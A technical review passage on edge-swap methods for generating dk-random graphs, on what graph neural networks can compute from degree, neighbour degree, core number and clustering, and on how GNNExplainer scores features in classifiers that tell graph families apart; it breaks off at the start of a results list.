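Mahadevan and colleagues extended the method to 2k. They start with unconnected edges and label each end with a degree, so that the number of edges with each pair of labels matches the joint degree distribution. They then merge random groups of *k* ends labelled *k* into nodes of degree *k*. They could not do the same for 3k, because wedges and triangles share edges and so cannot be assembled independently.

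### Whether swaps can reach every graph

Repeated 1k swaps can reach every graph with the same degrees as the starting network. The idea of the proof is easiest to see if we allow self-loops and double edges. Suppose the target graph has an edge *u*–*v* that the current graph lacks. Since *u* and *v* have the same degrees in both graphs, the current graph must have an edge *u*–*x* and an edge *v*–*y* that the target lacks. Replacing these with *u*–*v* and *x*–*y* brings the graph at least one edge closer to the target. The argument is harder for simple graphs, since *x*–*y* might already exist, but Fosdick and colleagues list several independent proofs, the earliest from 1962.

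For 2k, Orsini and colleagues cite a proof by Czabarka, Dutle, Erdős and Miklós that a sequence of restricted swaps can turn any graph into any other with the same joint degree distribution.

For 3k, most researchers believe that no edge-swapping operation reaches every allowed graph, according to Orsini and colleagues, though nobody has proved it. Mahadevan and colleagues counted the swaps available at the start for a model of an Internet router network with 939 nodes and 988 edges:

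| Level kept | Possible first swaps |
|---|---|
| 0k | 435,546,699 |
| 1k | 477,905 |
| 2k | 326,409 |
| 3k | 146 |

Of the 146 swaps at 3k, 102 obviously leave the shape of the graph unchanged. Mahadevan and colleagues found that their 3k graphs were almost identical to the original Internet maps, and concluded that 3k captures essentially everything about them. But with so few swaps available, the procedure might stay close to the original graph even if very different 3k graphs exist.

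One way to check is to start from a 2k-random graph instead and move towards 3k by favouring swaps that bring its wedge and triangle counts closer to the target. Mahadevan and colleagues reported good matches with this method. Orsini and colleagues tried a similar one on six real networks, and it did not converge on any of them. The mismatch fell quickly at first but remained large however long the program ran.

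Matching only the clustering is easier. For 2.1k and 2.5k, Orsini and colleagues start from a 2k-random graph and accept each restricted swap with probability

$$p = \min\left(1,\ e^{-\beta\,\Delta H}\right)$$

where *H* is the distance between the current and the target clustering, Δ*H* is the change that the swap would cause, and β sets how strict the rule is. The program always accepts swaps that reduce the distance. If a swap would increase it by 0.01, the program accepts it 37% of the time at β = 100 and almost never at β = 1,000. The program raises β gradually, so that the graph can move freely at first and settles near the target later. Orsini and colleagues have no proof that this samples the 2.1k and 2.5k graphs uniformly, and they name this as the main caveat of their approach.

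### Why rejected swaps must count

Even if swaps can reach every graph, they might reach some more often than others. Fosdick and colleagues prove that the 1k algorithm above samples all simple graphs with the given degrees equally often in the long run. Their proof depends on step 3, where a rejected swap counts as another visit to the current graph. They note that incorrect implementations tend to leave out these repeat visits.

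The hexagon shows what goes wrong. If six numbered nodes all have degree 2, they can form 60 different hexagons or 10 different pairs of triangles. A uniform sampler should therefore return a pair of triangles one time in seven, or 14%. Six edges form 15 pairs with two re-pairings each, so every graph has 30 possible swaps:

| Current graph | Swaps to a hexagon | Swaps to two triangles | Swaps that leave the graph unchanged |
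|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagon | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| Two triangles | 18 | 0 | 12 |

With all 30 swaps counted, the uniform distribution is stable because the 60 hexagons have 60 × 3 = 180 swaps leading to pairs of triangles, and the 10 pairs of triangles have 10 × 18 = 180 swaps leading back.

If the program keeps drawing until it finds a swap that changes the graph, and counts only those swaps, it visits each graph in proportion to the number of such swaps, which is 12 for a hexagon and 18 for a pair of triangles. Pairs of triangles then make up 180 / (720 + 180) = 20% of the sample instead of 14%, and the average clustering coefficient is 0.20 instead of 0.14.

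A program can safely skip swaps that would create a self-loop because, as Fosdick and colleagues point out, the number of such swaps depends only on the degrees. It must still count rejected swaps that would create a double edge as steps, since their number varies from graph to graph.

Orsini and colleagues discarded the forbidden swaps in their experiments, and they acknowledge that their sampling is not exactly uniform. They argue that the bias is small in networks with power-law degrees and that the corrected methods are hard to implement efficiently. They also say they could not extend the corrections to 2.1k and 2.5k. They credit the corrections to 2009 work by Coolen, Annibale and co-workers. Roberts and Coolen published an unbiased method for directed networks in 2012.

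A small bias of this kind does less harm in a classification test than in a significance test. Each graph still has exactly the statistics its class requires, so its label is correct. But the expected differences between the classes should then be measured on the generated graphs, because theoretical values assume uniform sampling.

### How many swaps are enough

The 1k guarantee holds only in the long run, and mathematical bounds on how long that takes are of little practical use. One bound that Dutta and colleagues quote, for graphs whose degrees are not too unequal, grows as

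$$k_{\max}^{14}\,(2m)^{10}\,\log(2m)$$

where *m* is the number of edges and *k*ₘₐₓ the largest degree. With 100 edges and a largest degree of 3, this expression is already above 10³⁰.

In practice, researchers have used rules of thumb to decide how many swaps to perform. Mahadevan and colleagues count the possible first swaps, excluding those that obviously keep the network's shape, and perform ten times as many swaps as remain. They then continue swapping to check that the measured properties no longer change. Orsini and colleagues perform 100 swaps per edge.

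Dutta and colleagues developed a statistical test for 1k. It tracks the degree assortativity, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how strongly nodes of similar degree link to each other. This takes little computation, because a program can update the value after each swap from the degrees of the four nodes involved. The test checks whether recent values are still drifting or only fluctuating around a fixed level.

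Dutta and colleagues applied their convergence test to 509 networks with between 16 and 30,269 nodes, some of which allowed self-loops or double edges. To check whether the test stopped too early, they compared assortativity values at the stopping point with those after 1,000 swaps per edge. Early stops were no more frequent than expected by chance. The Raftery–Lewis diagnostic, a standard alternative, stopped too early for more than 90% of the networks. They report that clustering, path lengths and the numbers of triangles and squares had also settled by the time their test detected convergence.

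Convergence typically took about 20 steps per edge. For most sparse simple graphs, two more steps per edge were enough to make the next sample effectively independent of the last. For the BA graph with 891 edges, this means roughly 18,000 steps before the first sample and 1,800 between samples, which takes a computer very little time.

Assortativity is undefined when all nodes have the same degree, so it could not be used to monitor the hexagon. The test results apply only to swaps that preserve only the degree sequence. Swaps for 2k are more restricted and have fewer moves available, so 20 steps per edge may not be enough for them.

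Stopping the swaps too early would affect a classification test. A 1k graph made with too few swaps retains some of the original network's neighbour degrees and clustering, so it resembles a 2k graph more than it should. The difference between the classes then depends partly on when the program stopped.

### What each level reproduces in six real networks

Orsini and colleagues generated 20 random graphs at each level from 0k to 2.5k for six networks:

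- US airports joined by direct flights (500 nodes and 2,980 edges)
- small regions of a human brain with strongly correlated activity in a scan (17,455 and 67,895)
- words that appear next to each other in Darwin's *The Origin of Species* (7,377 and 44,205)
- the organisations that run parts of the Internet, joined by business relationships (20,906 and 42,994)
- users of the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) who vouch for each other's identity (10,680 and 24,316)
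- interacting human proteins (4,099 and 13,355)

The table shows the lowest level that closely reproduced each property, according to their descriptions. Neighbour degrees and clustering are averages over the nodes of each degree. Betweenness measures how many shortest paths run through a node.

| Network | Neighbour degrees | Clustering | Core numbers | Betweenness | Path lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
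| Airports | 2k | 2.1k | 2k | 2k | 2.5k |
| Brain | 2k | 2.5k | 2.5k | not reached | not reached |
| Words | 1k | 1k | 2k | 1k or 2k | 1k |
| Internet | 1k | 2.5k | 2k | 1k | 1k |
| PGP users | 2k | 2.5k | 2.5k | 2.5k | 2.5k |
| Proteins | 1k | 2.5k | 2k | 2k | 2.5k |

(For betweenness in the word network, the main text of the paper gives 1k and the supplement 2k.)

Some of these results hold by definition, since 2k fixes the neighbour degrees and 2.5k fixes the clustering. The core numbers are more informative because none of the levels fixes them exactly. Even so, 2k was enough to reproduce them in four networks, and 2.5k in the other two. Orsini and colleagues conclude that many properties of real networks, including some global ones, follow from degrees, degree correlations and clustering, and that researchers should concentrate on explaining those three.

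The brain network is the main exception. It consists of two weakly connected halves, and random swaps destroy this division by connecting nodes in one half to nodes in the other. In most cases, the randomised networks also poorly reproduced community structure, the division of a network into densely connected groups. A group depends on the arrangement of many edges, which counts of small subgraphs do not capture.

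A higher level can also match the original network less closely. Orsini and colleagues measured the gap between the two largest eigenvalues of each network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for every pair of joined nodes and a 0 for every other pair. A large gap indicates a well-connected network. For the network of PGP users, the gap was 4.3 in the original, 5.5 at 1k, 18.0 at 2k and 4.7 at 2.5k. Keeping the joint degree distribution without the clustering (2k) moved the gap much further from its original value than keeping the degrees alone (1k).

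The table also shows that the contrast between 1k and 2k depends on the network. The 2k graphs match the original's neighbour degrees exactly, and for words, the Internet and proteins, Orsini and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between the 1k graphs and the original on this feature either. A classifier that relied on it would struggle to tell 1k from 2k graphs for these networks. The two levels still differ in other ways. For the Internet, the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix averaged 56.0 at 1k and 61.2 at 2k, with standard deviations of only 0.33 and 0.03, so this value alone would separate the two classes almost perfectly.

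## What a graph neural network can use to tell the families apart

A classifier can use a difference between two graph families only if its layers can turn that difference into a number. For the simplest networks, we can calculate these numbers exactly.

### What pooling and message passing compute

Let *A* be the adjacency matrix of a graph with *N* nodes and *M* edges, **1** a column of *N* ones, and **k** the column of node degrees. Multiplying a column of node values by *A* replaces each value with the sum of the neighbours' values, so **k** = *A***1**. Mean pooling multiplies a column of node values by **1**ᵀ/*N*.

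Suppose that degree is the only input and that the network contains no nonlinear functions. Pooling the degrees directly gives the mean degree:

$$\frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}^{T}\mathbf{k} = \frac{2M}{N}$$

If all graphs have the same numbers of nodes and edges, this value is the same in both classes, so a classifier given only this value can do no better than chance.

One summing step before pooling changes this. Since **1**ᵀ*A* = **k**ᵀ, the result is

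$$\frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}^{T}A\mathbf{k} = \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{k}^{T}\mathbf{k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i k_i^2$$

Each node sends its degree to all its neighbours, so a node with 50 edges adds 50 to the total 50 times. The pooled value is the mean squared degree, which is about 41 for the ER graphs with 300 nodes and about 70 for the BA graphs.

An averaging step divides each node's sum by its degree. In matrix form, it multiplies by *D*⁻¹*A*, where *D* is the diagonal matrix of degrees. Applying it to the degree vector **k** gives each node the average degree of its neighbours, and pooling returns the mean of these averages.

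Two summing steps give

$$\frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}^{T}A^2\mathbf{k} = \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{k}^{T}A\mathbf{k} = \frac{2}{N}\sum_{\text{edges } i–j} k_i k_j$$

This is the first summed value that depends on which nodes are joined. For fixed degrees, it is larger when high-degree nodes link to each other.

The five-node graph and the version of it produced by an edge swap in the previous section have the same degrees, so they show which operations respond to the wiring:

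| Pooled value, with degree as the only input | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| No message passing | 2 | 2 |
| One summing step | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| One averaging step | 2.2 | 2.33 |
| Two summing steps | 9.6 | 9.2 |

A nonlinear function can recover the spread of the degrees without any message passing. The usual choice is ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit that computes max(0, *k* − 14) is positive at about 15 nodes in the BA graph and at no more than one in the ER graph. But the four input features are never negative, so a first-layer ReLU unit with positive weights and no offset behaves exactly like a linear one.

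All the models of Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov have at least one message-passing layer before the first pooling, so they can all use degree to tell the families apart, even though the plain average degree is useless for this.

### Inputs that can replace one another

Now give the network average neighbour degree as its input instead of degree, and apply one summing step:

$$\frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}^{T}A\,(D^{-1}A\mathbf{k}) = \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{k}^{T}D^{-1}A\mathbf{k} = \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}^{T}A\mathbf{k}$$

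This is again the mean squared degree. For the five-node graph, both inputs give 4.4. Two linear networks could therefore produce identical outputs on every graph, even though one uses only degree and the other only average neighbour degree.

The equality holds for one summing step followed by pooling. With nonlinear functions or more layers, the two inputs generally give different values. But a network that receives only degrees can compute average neighbour degrees in one averaging step, so the two inputs remain partly interchangeable.

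Core numbers are harder to derive from degrees. To find the 4-core, a network can mark every node with at least four neighbours, then repeatedly unmark nodes with fewer than four marked neighbours. Each repetition sums over neighbours and applies a threshold, so a four-layer network could carry out only the first few. This approximation may still be useful, because a model only needs to separate the classes.

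Message passing cannot derive clustering from the other three features. As Loukas (2020) recounts in *How hard is to distinguish graphs with graph neural networks?*, a message-passing network without informative node inputs can distinguish at most the graphs that the Weisfeiler–Leman test distinguishes. This test repeatedly relabels each node according to its own label and the collection of its neighbours' labels. If all nodes have the same degree, their labels start equal and stay equal, so the test cannot distinguish between regular graphs of the same size and degree.

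The hexagon and the pair of triangles from the previous section are such a case. Clustering is the only one of the four input features that differs between them, so a network without it returns the same output for both, whatever its depth.

Loukas also proves that to tell all connected graphs apart, a network must be able to exchange an amount of information that grows with the square of the number of nodes. Classifying graphs by family is far less demanding, since one average may be enough.

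### Randomised versions of one network

All dk graphs made from one network have the same mean degree, but the 0k graphs have different degree sequences from the rest. One summing step or a suitable ReLU unit can reveal the difference.

Separating 1k from 2k graphs is harder because all 1k and 2k graphs of a given network have the same degrees. Any function of a node's own degree has the same average in both classes, so applying a nonlinear function before message passing does not help. One linear summing step does not help either, because it yields the mean squared degree, which is also the same in both classes. A graph neural network with degree as its only input needs an averaging step, a second summing step, or a nonlinear function between the first summing step and pooling.

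An explanation that assigns high importance to degree is not necessarily wrong in this task. The degrees themselves carry no information about the class, but a model can use them to compute neighbour degrees, which do.

The 2k graphs have a further peculiarity. The joint degree distribution fixes not only the mean of their average neighbour degree but also **k**ᵀ*A***k**/*N*, since each edge's contribution depends only on the degrees at its two ends. The same is true of a linear GCN step applied to degrees: leaving aside the node's own contribution, an edge between nodes *i* and *j* adds

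$$\sqrt{k_i/k_j} + \sqrt{k_j/k_i}$$

to the sum over all nodes. Each of these pooled values is identical in all 2k graphs of a network, whereas it varies from one 1k graph to the next.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov trained a separate model for each of their four networks, using 100 graphs per level. Any new 2k graph of the same network would have exactly the same pooled values as the 2k graphs in the training data. A sufficiently flexible classifier could learn to recognise those values, even if the values for the 1k graphs fell both above and below them. This may contribute to the perfect accuracy on networks whose 1k and 2k graphs have very similar average neighbour degrees. A model that relied on these values would have learned a constant of one network, not a general rule about degree correlations.

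### What early models extracted from the edges alone

In 2019, Dehmamy and colleagues studied what a GNN can learn about a graph when given no structural features as input. Every node had the same input value, 1, so a network had to compute even the node degrees itself. They compared three propagation rules: summing (*A*), averaging (*D*⁻¹*A*), and the scaling used in a GCN (*D*^(−1/2)*AD*^(−1/2)).

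Averaging fails at the first step because the average of any number of ones is 1. In one experiment on BA graphs with 20 nodes, a single summing layer learned to output each node's degree from 50 training examples, while a single averaging layer failed no matter how many examples it received.

The number of layers also affects what a network can learn. The number of walks of length *p* that start at a node is its degree for *p* = 1 and the sum of its neighbours' degrees for *p* = 2. Dehmamy and colleagues show that a network with fewer than *p* layers cannot in general learn this count. With more layers, the last layer may no longer have access to the shorter walks, but passing every layer's output to the final stage solves this. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov's models similarly pool after each layer, so adding layers does not remove what the first ones computed.

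The classification test used 5,000 graphs, half of them BA and half ER. The BA graphs were split evenly between *m* = 1, *N*/8, *N*/4, 3*N*/8 and *N*/2, and the ER graphs used four different edge probabilities. Models with the same number of parameters but different propagation rules reached these accuracies:

| Propagation rules | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Summing | 53.5% |
| GCN scaling | 76.9% |
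| Summing and GCN scaling | 89.4% |
| Summing, GCN scaling and averaging | 98.8% |

Summing alone did little better than chance, although the mean squared degree clearly separates ER from BA graphs with equal edge counts. A likely reason is that the edge counts here were not equal. Dehmamy and colleagues call them similar, but a BA graph with 30 nodes has 29 edges for *m* = 1 and 225 for *m* = 15. The mean squared degree then depends more on a graph's density than on which process produced it. Rules that divide by degree remove much of this effect.

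The gain from adding averaging also fits the derivations above. Averaging is useless on a column of ones, but after a summing step has computed the degrees, averaging gives each node the average degree of its neighbours.

In further tests, adding a layer could raise accuracy by at least 5%, while widening the layers made very little difference. Accuracy reached 100% on graphs with 50 or more nodes. Perfect accuracy in telling ER from BA graphs is therefore unsurprising when the graphs have 300 nodes and the inputs are structural features.

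### Matching the degrees of Barabási–Albert graphs

Dehmamy and colleagues anticipated the objection that the difference in degree distributions makes the task easy. In a second test, they replaced the ER graphs with BA graphs rewired by joining half-edges at random, which is close to comparing BA graphs with their own 1k versions. The highest accuracy in this test was 90%.

They also compared the two classes by conventional means. For graphs with 30 nodes, they compared the distributions of walk counts of length 1 to 4 using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gaps between a BA graph and a rewired one were almost the same as those between two BA graphs, so a GNN that reached 90% must have used a difference that this comparison missed.

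Comparing families with matched degrees is a better control than comparing ER with BA because it rules out some explanations in advance. No function of a node's own degree can separate the classes, so an explanation that refers only to the presence of hubs must be wrong.

Matching degrees still leaves some trace of how a BA graph grew. A BA graph with *m* = 3 has no 4-cores because of how it grows, but random rewiring can create them. By a rough calculation, more than a quarter of the nodes in a rewired 300-node graph are in a 4-core, although the graph's degrees are unchanged. Core number should therefore still separate the classes well if the model receives the same four features as in Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov's study. They did not run this comparison.

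Part of the 90% accuracy could come from artefacts of the rewiring. The procedure that Dehmamy and colleagues describe has no step that rejects self-loops or double edges. With 30 nodes and *m* = 15, randomly pairing half-edges produces more than seven self-loops on average, and many double edges. A graph neural network could detect rewired graphs from these edges if they were kept, or from the lower degrees if they were deleted. Rewiring with edge swaps that keep the graph simple would avoid the problem.

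### Very deep networks and equal degrees

Depth helped in these experiments, but beyond a certain point it can destroy information. Repeated averaging works like a random walk. After enough steps, a walker's position no longer depends on where it started, and the probability of finding it at a node is proportional to the node's degree. In a connected graph that contains at least one cycle of odd length, repeated averaging of any input *h* therefore brings every node to the same value:

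$$\frac{\sum_i k_i h_i}{2M}$$

If *h* is the degree, this value is the mean squared degree divided by the mean degree. It differs between ER and BA graphs but is identical for all 1k and 2k graphs of the same network, so it no longer shows the difference in neighbour degrees that one averaging step reveals.

Magner, Baranwal and Hero (2019), in *Fundamental Limits of Deep Graph Convolutional Networks*, proved a theorem based on this idea for GCNs that average over neighbours. In their random graph models, each node has a hidden position, and the positions of two nodes determine the probability of an edge between them. Two such models have equal degree profiles if their expected degrees, divided by the overall mean, have the same distribution.

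If two models have equal degree profiles, then by the theorem a network whose depth exceeds a constant times log *N* maps graphs from both to almost the same vector. Random noise of size about 1/*N*, comparable to the vectors' entries, then keeps the error rate of any classifier above a positive constant. This error bound applies to slightly adjusted versions of the two models, which converge to the originals as *N* grows. The proof assumes that the weights stay bounded and that the nonlinear function is smooth, as tanh is.

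They also prove a converse, that a sufficiently deep network can separate large graphs almost perfectly without training if the degree profiles differ enough relative to the noise. Equal degree profiles are therefore the only obstacle of this kind.

Experiments by Magner and colleagues show that shallow networks can avoid the limit. They generated 200 graphs with 1,000 nodes each, using two versions of the stochastic block model, which divides nodes into groups and gives each pair of groups its own edge probability. In the first version, the edge probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4 inside the two groups and 0.2 between them. In the second, their formula gives 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. (A figure caption prints 0.7 in place of 0.5, which would not give the two versions equal expected degrees.) A two-layer network learned to tell the versions apart, and its training and test losses fell to zero. With more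 layers, up to eight, the loss no longer reached zero.

The theorem covers only dense graphs, in which every pair of nodes has an edge with at least some fixed probability, so the mean degree must grow in proportion to *N*. BA graphs with *m* = 3 have a mean degree near 6 at any size, as do ER graphs with the same number of edges. The real networks behind the dk graphs are also sparse, and Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov used at most four layers. The theorem therefore doesn't establish anything definite about their models, but it does show why the number of layers can change which differences between two classes a network can still use.

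A shorter version, *The Power of Graph Convolutional Networks to Distinguish Random Graph Models* (2020), leaves open whether other nonlinear designs could avoid the limit. It also mentions work on replacing the averaging matrix with the matrix of a different random walk on the same graph.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

There is still little theory about what trained networks learn, and recent evidence is mostly experimental. According to *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (2026), the statistical analysis of GNNs on random graphs remains relatively unexplored, and only a few works analyse networks with learned parameters.

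Dyer, Ahluwalia and Zarrin (2025), in *Feature-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks for Classification of Synthetic Graph Generative Models*, trained six GNN architectures on 2,000 graphs of roughly 5,000 to 10,000 nodes each. The five families were ER graphs, BA graphs, stochastic block models, Watts–Strogatz graphs (rings with some edges rewired at random) and Holme–Kim graphs (a variant of BA with more triangles). The models received structural features, including degree, degree variance, clustering and assortativity.

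GraphSAGE and a graph transformer tied for the best accuracy, at 98.5%. A GCN reached 97.5%, a GIN 96.25% and the original GAT 82%. GraphSAGE averages over neighbours, but this did not hurt its accuracy here, presumably because its inputs already included degree. All six networks, and a support vector machine given only the features, classified every BA graph correctly. Most errors involved stochastic block models, which become ER graphs when all their edge probabilities are equal.

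The support vector machine reached only 64.75% overall, and Dyer and colleagues conclude that message passing is important. However, they did not match the sizes of the graphs. Only the ER and stochastic block model families included graphs with more than 60,000 edges. The pooled degree, which is uninformative in a matched design, could therefore have contributed to the results.

The limits of message passing also appear in practice. *Studying and Improving Graph Neural Network-based Motif Estimation* (2025) studies GNNs that estimate how common various small subgraphs are in a graph. The estimates usually resembled the subgraph profile of a graph from the correct generator, so the models had learned something typical of each family. The estimates were always wrong for random regular graphs, as expected from the Weisfeiler–Leman limit, and the models were poor at distinguishing graphs from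 the same generator.

Even when two usable signals are known, which one a model learns can depend on the architecture and the training run. In *Exposing Inductive Biases of Deep Graph Networks through Explainable AI*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda examined planted-pattern benchmarks where a model can predict the class either by recognising the pattern or by finding nodes with at least three edges. Two architectures always learned the second rule. GIN and another convolutional network learned one rule or the other, depending on the number of layers and which solution training happened to reach. They inferred the rule by checking which of the two reference answers an explainer's node scores matched better, so their conclusion depends on that explainer being faithful.

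## What explanation methods reported on these tasks

Researchers have applied explainers to graph-family classifiers since at least 2020. In an early test, GNN-LRP gave a simple explanation based on hubs. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov later ran GNNExplainer on a much wider range of models, and its scores varied from model to model.

### A hub in a graph with 20 nodes

In *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020), Schnake, Eberle and colleagues trained GNNs to separate two classes of 20-node graphs. The first class is BA graphs with *m* = 1. Each graph starts as two joined nodes, and every new node links to one existing node. In the second class, the 5th, 10th, 15th and 20th new nodes link to two existing nodes, and the probability of choosing a node is inversely proportional to its degree. This weighting spreads the edges more evenly, so large hubs rarely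 form.

Because every node had the input value 1, the first layer essentially computed degrees, and the second combined the degrees of neighbouring nodes. A two-layer GIN reached over 95% accuracy.

GNN-LRP works backwards from the model's output. At each layer, it divides a node's score among the nodes that sent messages to it, in proportion to their contributions. With two layers, each final score belongs to a walk of two steps, where a step can stay at the same node. The five-node graph from the first section has 47 such walks. A node of degree *k* is the middle node of (*k* + 1)² walks, so a hub with nine neighbours is the middle node of 100 walks, compared with 4 for a node with one neighbour.

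Schnake and colleagues show that, in one BA graph, walks that passed through the hub or stayed there contributed most to the prediction. Nodes with a single edge and chains of low-degree nodes were irrelevant or counted slightly against it.

This explanation fits the way the graphs were grown, but the classes also differ in their number of edges. A BA graph with 20 nodes and *m* = 1 always has 19 edges, whereas the graphs in the second class have at least 22. The average degree alone could therefore separate the classes, and a summing layer followed by mean pooling can compute it. The GIN could have relied partly on the number of edges even though relevance was concentrated on the hub.

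The other explainers gave broadly compatible explanations of the same graph. An older method that scores only nodes highlighted the relevant nodes but did not show whether a node mattered by itself or because of its neighbours. GNN-GI, a simpler gradient-based method related to GNN-LRP, gave large positive or negative scores to several other regions. GNNExplainer's result agreed with GNN-LRP's but was sparser and less detailed.

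Schnake and colleagues also tested the explanations on many graphs. In one test, they added nodes to an empty graph, using the explanation to choose the order that should raise the model's output fastest. In the other, they removed nodes from the full graph, choosing those that should change the output least. They averaged the output, or its change, over the whole sequence, so a good explanation has a high value for adding and a low one for removing:

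| Explainer | GCN, adding | GIN, adding | GCN, removing | GIN, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-LRP | 2.72 | 3.92 | 1.93 | 2.85 |
| GNNExplainer | 2.65 | 3.81 | 2.10 | 3.05 |
| Node scores from relevance propagation | 2.29 | 3.60 | 2.55 | 3.20 |
| GNN-GI | 1.86 | 3.23 | 2.20 | 3.22 |
| Node scores from gradients | 2.00 | 2.96 | 2.36 | 3.96 |
| Random order | 0.75 | 1.39 | 3.39 | 4.89 |

In this comparison by the inventors of GNN-LRP, all the explainers beat a random order on the GCN and the GIN. On a third architecture, a spectral network, gradient-based node scores did worse than random in both tests. When adding nodes, GNNExplainer was less than 3% behind GNN-LRP for the GCN and the GIN, but about 43% behind for the spectral network (1.30 against 2.29). GNNExplainer's edge scores evidently contained information about these models. The experiment did not test feature scores, because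 every node had the same single input.

### How GNNExplainer computes its scores

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for a small subgraph $G_S$ and a subset of its node features $X_S$ that together preserve as much information as possible about the prediction *Y*. They express this as a maximisation of mutual information:

$$\max_{G_S,\,X_S}\ \mathrm{MI}(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)$$

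Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The trained model does not change, so *H*(*Y*) is constant, and the best explanation is the one that leaves the least uncertainty in the model's prediction.

Searching all subgraphs is impossible, since 891 edges have more than 10²⁶⁸ subsets. GNNExplainer therefore gives every edge a score between 0 and 1 instead of keeping or deleting it, and optimizes the scores by gradient descent. To explain a particular label *y*, Ying and colleagues replace the entropy with the loss −log *P*(*y*), where *P*(*y*) is the probability the model assigns to that label on the masked input.

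According to PyG's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer*, the library's version works as follows for one graph:

1. Draw a random number close to 0 for every edge and for every feature at every node. A sigmoid function turns each number into a score close to 0.5.
2. Multiply each feature value by its score and each message by the score of its edge, then run the trained model.
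3. Compute the loss, which includes penalties on the scores.
4. Adjust the numbers from step 1 to reduce the loss, leaving the model's weights unchanged.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, by default 100 times in total, and return the scores.

With one score per feature per node, a graph with 300 nodes and four features has 1,200 feature scores. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov define a feature's importance as the mean of its 300 scores. Ying and colleagues instead describe a single score per feature, shared by all nodes, an option PyG also offers.

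The feature values come from the original graph, so lowering the score of edge A–D in the five-node graph weakens the messages between A and D, but node A's input degree still counts all three edges.

### What the penalties do

With PyG's default weights, the loss is

$$L = -\log P(y) + 0.005\sum_e m_e + \overline{H(m)} + \overline{f} + 0.1\,\overline{H(f)}$$

where *m* stands for the edge scores, *f* for the feature scores, and a bar for an average. For a single score *s*, *H*(*s*) = −*s* log *s* − (1 − *s*) log(1 − *s*). The two size terms push scores towards 0 and so keep the explanation small. The two entropy terms push scores away from 0.5, where *H* is largest, and so bring the mask closer to a yes-or-no choice.

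A feature can receive a low score even if the model uses it. Suppose that lowering the score of degree from 0.9 to 0.1 at every node reduces the probability of the predicted class from 99% to 90%. The first term of the loss rises by 0.095, but the average feature score falls by 0.2 because degree is one of four features. The entropy stays the same because *H*(0.9) = *H*(0.1). The total loss therefore falls, so the low score is the better explanation by this criterion.

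The outcome of such trade-offs depends on the implementation. DIG, another graph learning library, sums the feature scores in the size penalty, while PyG averages them. With one score for each of four features, the same weight makes DIG's penalty four times as strong as PyG's.

The edge penalty also grows with the number of edges. PyG normally stores an undirected edge as two directed ones, so the penalty starts at about 4.5 for a graph with 891 edges and at about 215 for the Internet network, which has 42,994. PyG's documentation suggests that users consider adjusting the penalty's weight to the average degree in their data.

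### Features with the value zero

PyG's version only multiplies features by a mask, unlike the published method. Ying and colleagues warn that multiplying can overlook an important feature whose values are near 0, so their method replaces the value of a low-scoring feature with one drawn at random from those in the graph.

The clustering coefficient is exactly 0 at any node without a triangle. Multiplying 0 by a score has no effect, and PyG's code returns a score of 0 for any mask entry that had no effect on the loss in the first step. In an ER graph with 300 nodes and 891 edges, about 73% of nodes have no triangle. If every other score stayed at its starting value of 0.5, the average would be about 0.14 for clustering and 0.5 for the other three features, so clustering would rank last before the explainer had learned anything about the model.

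This calculation assumes that the clustering coefficients enter the model unscaled and that each node has its own scores. Rescaling the features to a mean of 0, a common step before training, would remove the effect.

The default settings also limit the range of the scores. The optimiser, Adam, changes each number by roughly 0.01 per step, so 100 steps can move a score from 0.5 to about 0.27 or 0.73, but not much further. Scores close to 0 or 1 usually need more steps or a higher learning rate.

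### The design of the 2026 study

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov trained models on five datasets. The first consists of ER and BA graphs with 300 nodes and *m* = 3. Each of the others consists of 300 randomised versions of one real network, 100 each at 0k, 1k and 2k, which they generated by edge swaps. They chose four of the six networks that Orsini and colleagues had studied:

| Network | Nodes | Edges | Mean degree | Degree correlations in the 1k and 2k graphs |
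|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airports | 500 | 2,980 | 11.9 | weakly negative |
| Internet | 20,906 | 42,994 | 4.1 | negative |
| PGP users | 10,680 | 24,316 | 4.6 | weakly positive |
| Human proteins | 4,099 | 13,355 | 6.5 | weakly negative |

The correlations are as Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov describe them.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov trained 36 models on each dataset. They first trained a GCN, a GAT and a GIN, each with one, two, three and four layers, using the four input features from the first section. They then repeated the training with 16-dimensional node vectors, and again with a different random seed, the number that determines random choices such as a model's initial weights.

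They also checked, without using the models, that the classes differed. One measure, the graph geodesic distance, compares matrices derived from two graphs. It is 0 for identical graphs and has no upper limit. The distances were largest between ER and BA graphs, and they also clearly distinguished the 0k, 1k and 2k versions of the airport network.

They based their expectations on network theory. For distinguishing ER from BA graphs, they expected degree to matter most and the other three features to be irrelevant. For the dk graphs, they expected high scores for degree and average neighbour degree, because the levels differ in degree distributions and joint degree distributions.

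### Results for Erdős–Rényi and Barabási–Albert graphs

Every model classified the graphs with 100% accuracy, but degree was often not the top feature. For ER graphs, average neighbour degree and core number generally had the highest scores in the GCN, except with two layers. Degree scored no higher than these two features in the GAT either. The results for BA graphs were similar, although degree scored higher than both in the GCN with four layers.

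Neighbour degree and core number also differ sharply between these families, so their high scores differ from what was expected but do not show that the explainer was wrong.

Clustering scored low in every model, which Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov describe as the only agreement with theory. This is weak evidence that the explainer worked, because PyG's treatment of zeros could produce a low clustering score by itself, as the calculation for ER graphs shows. The two families also differ in clustering at this size, and a model could have used that difference.

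The scores varied in several ways:

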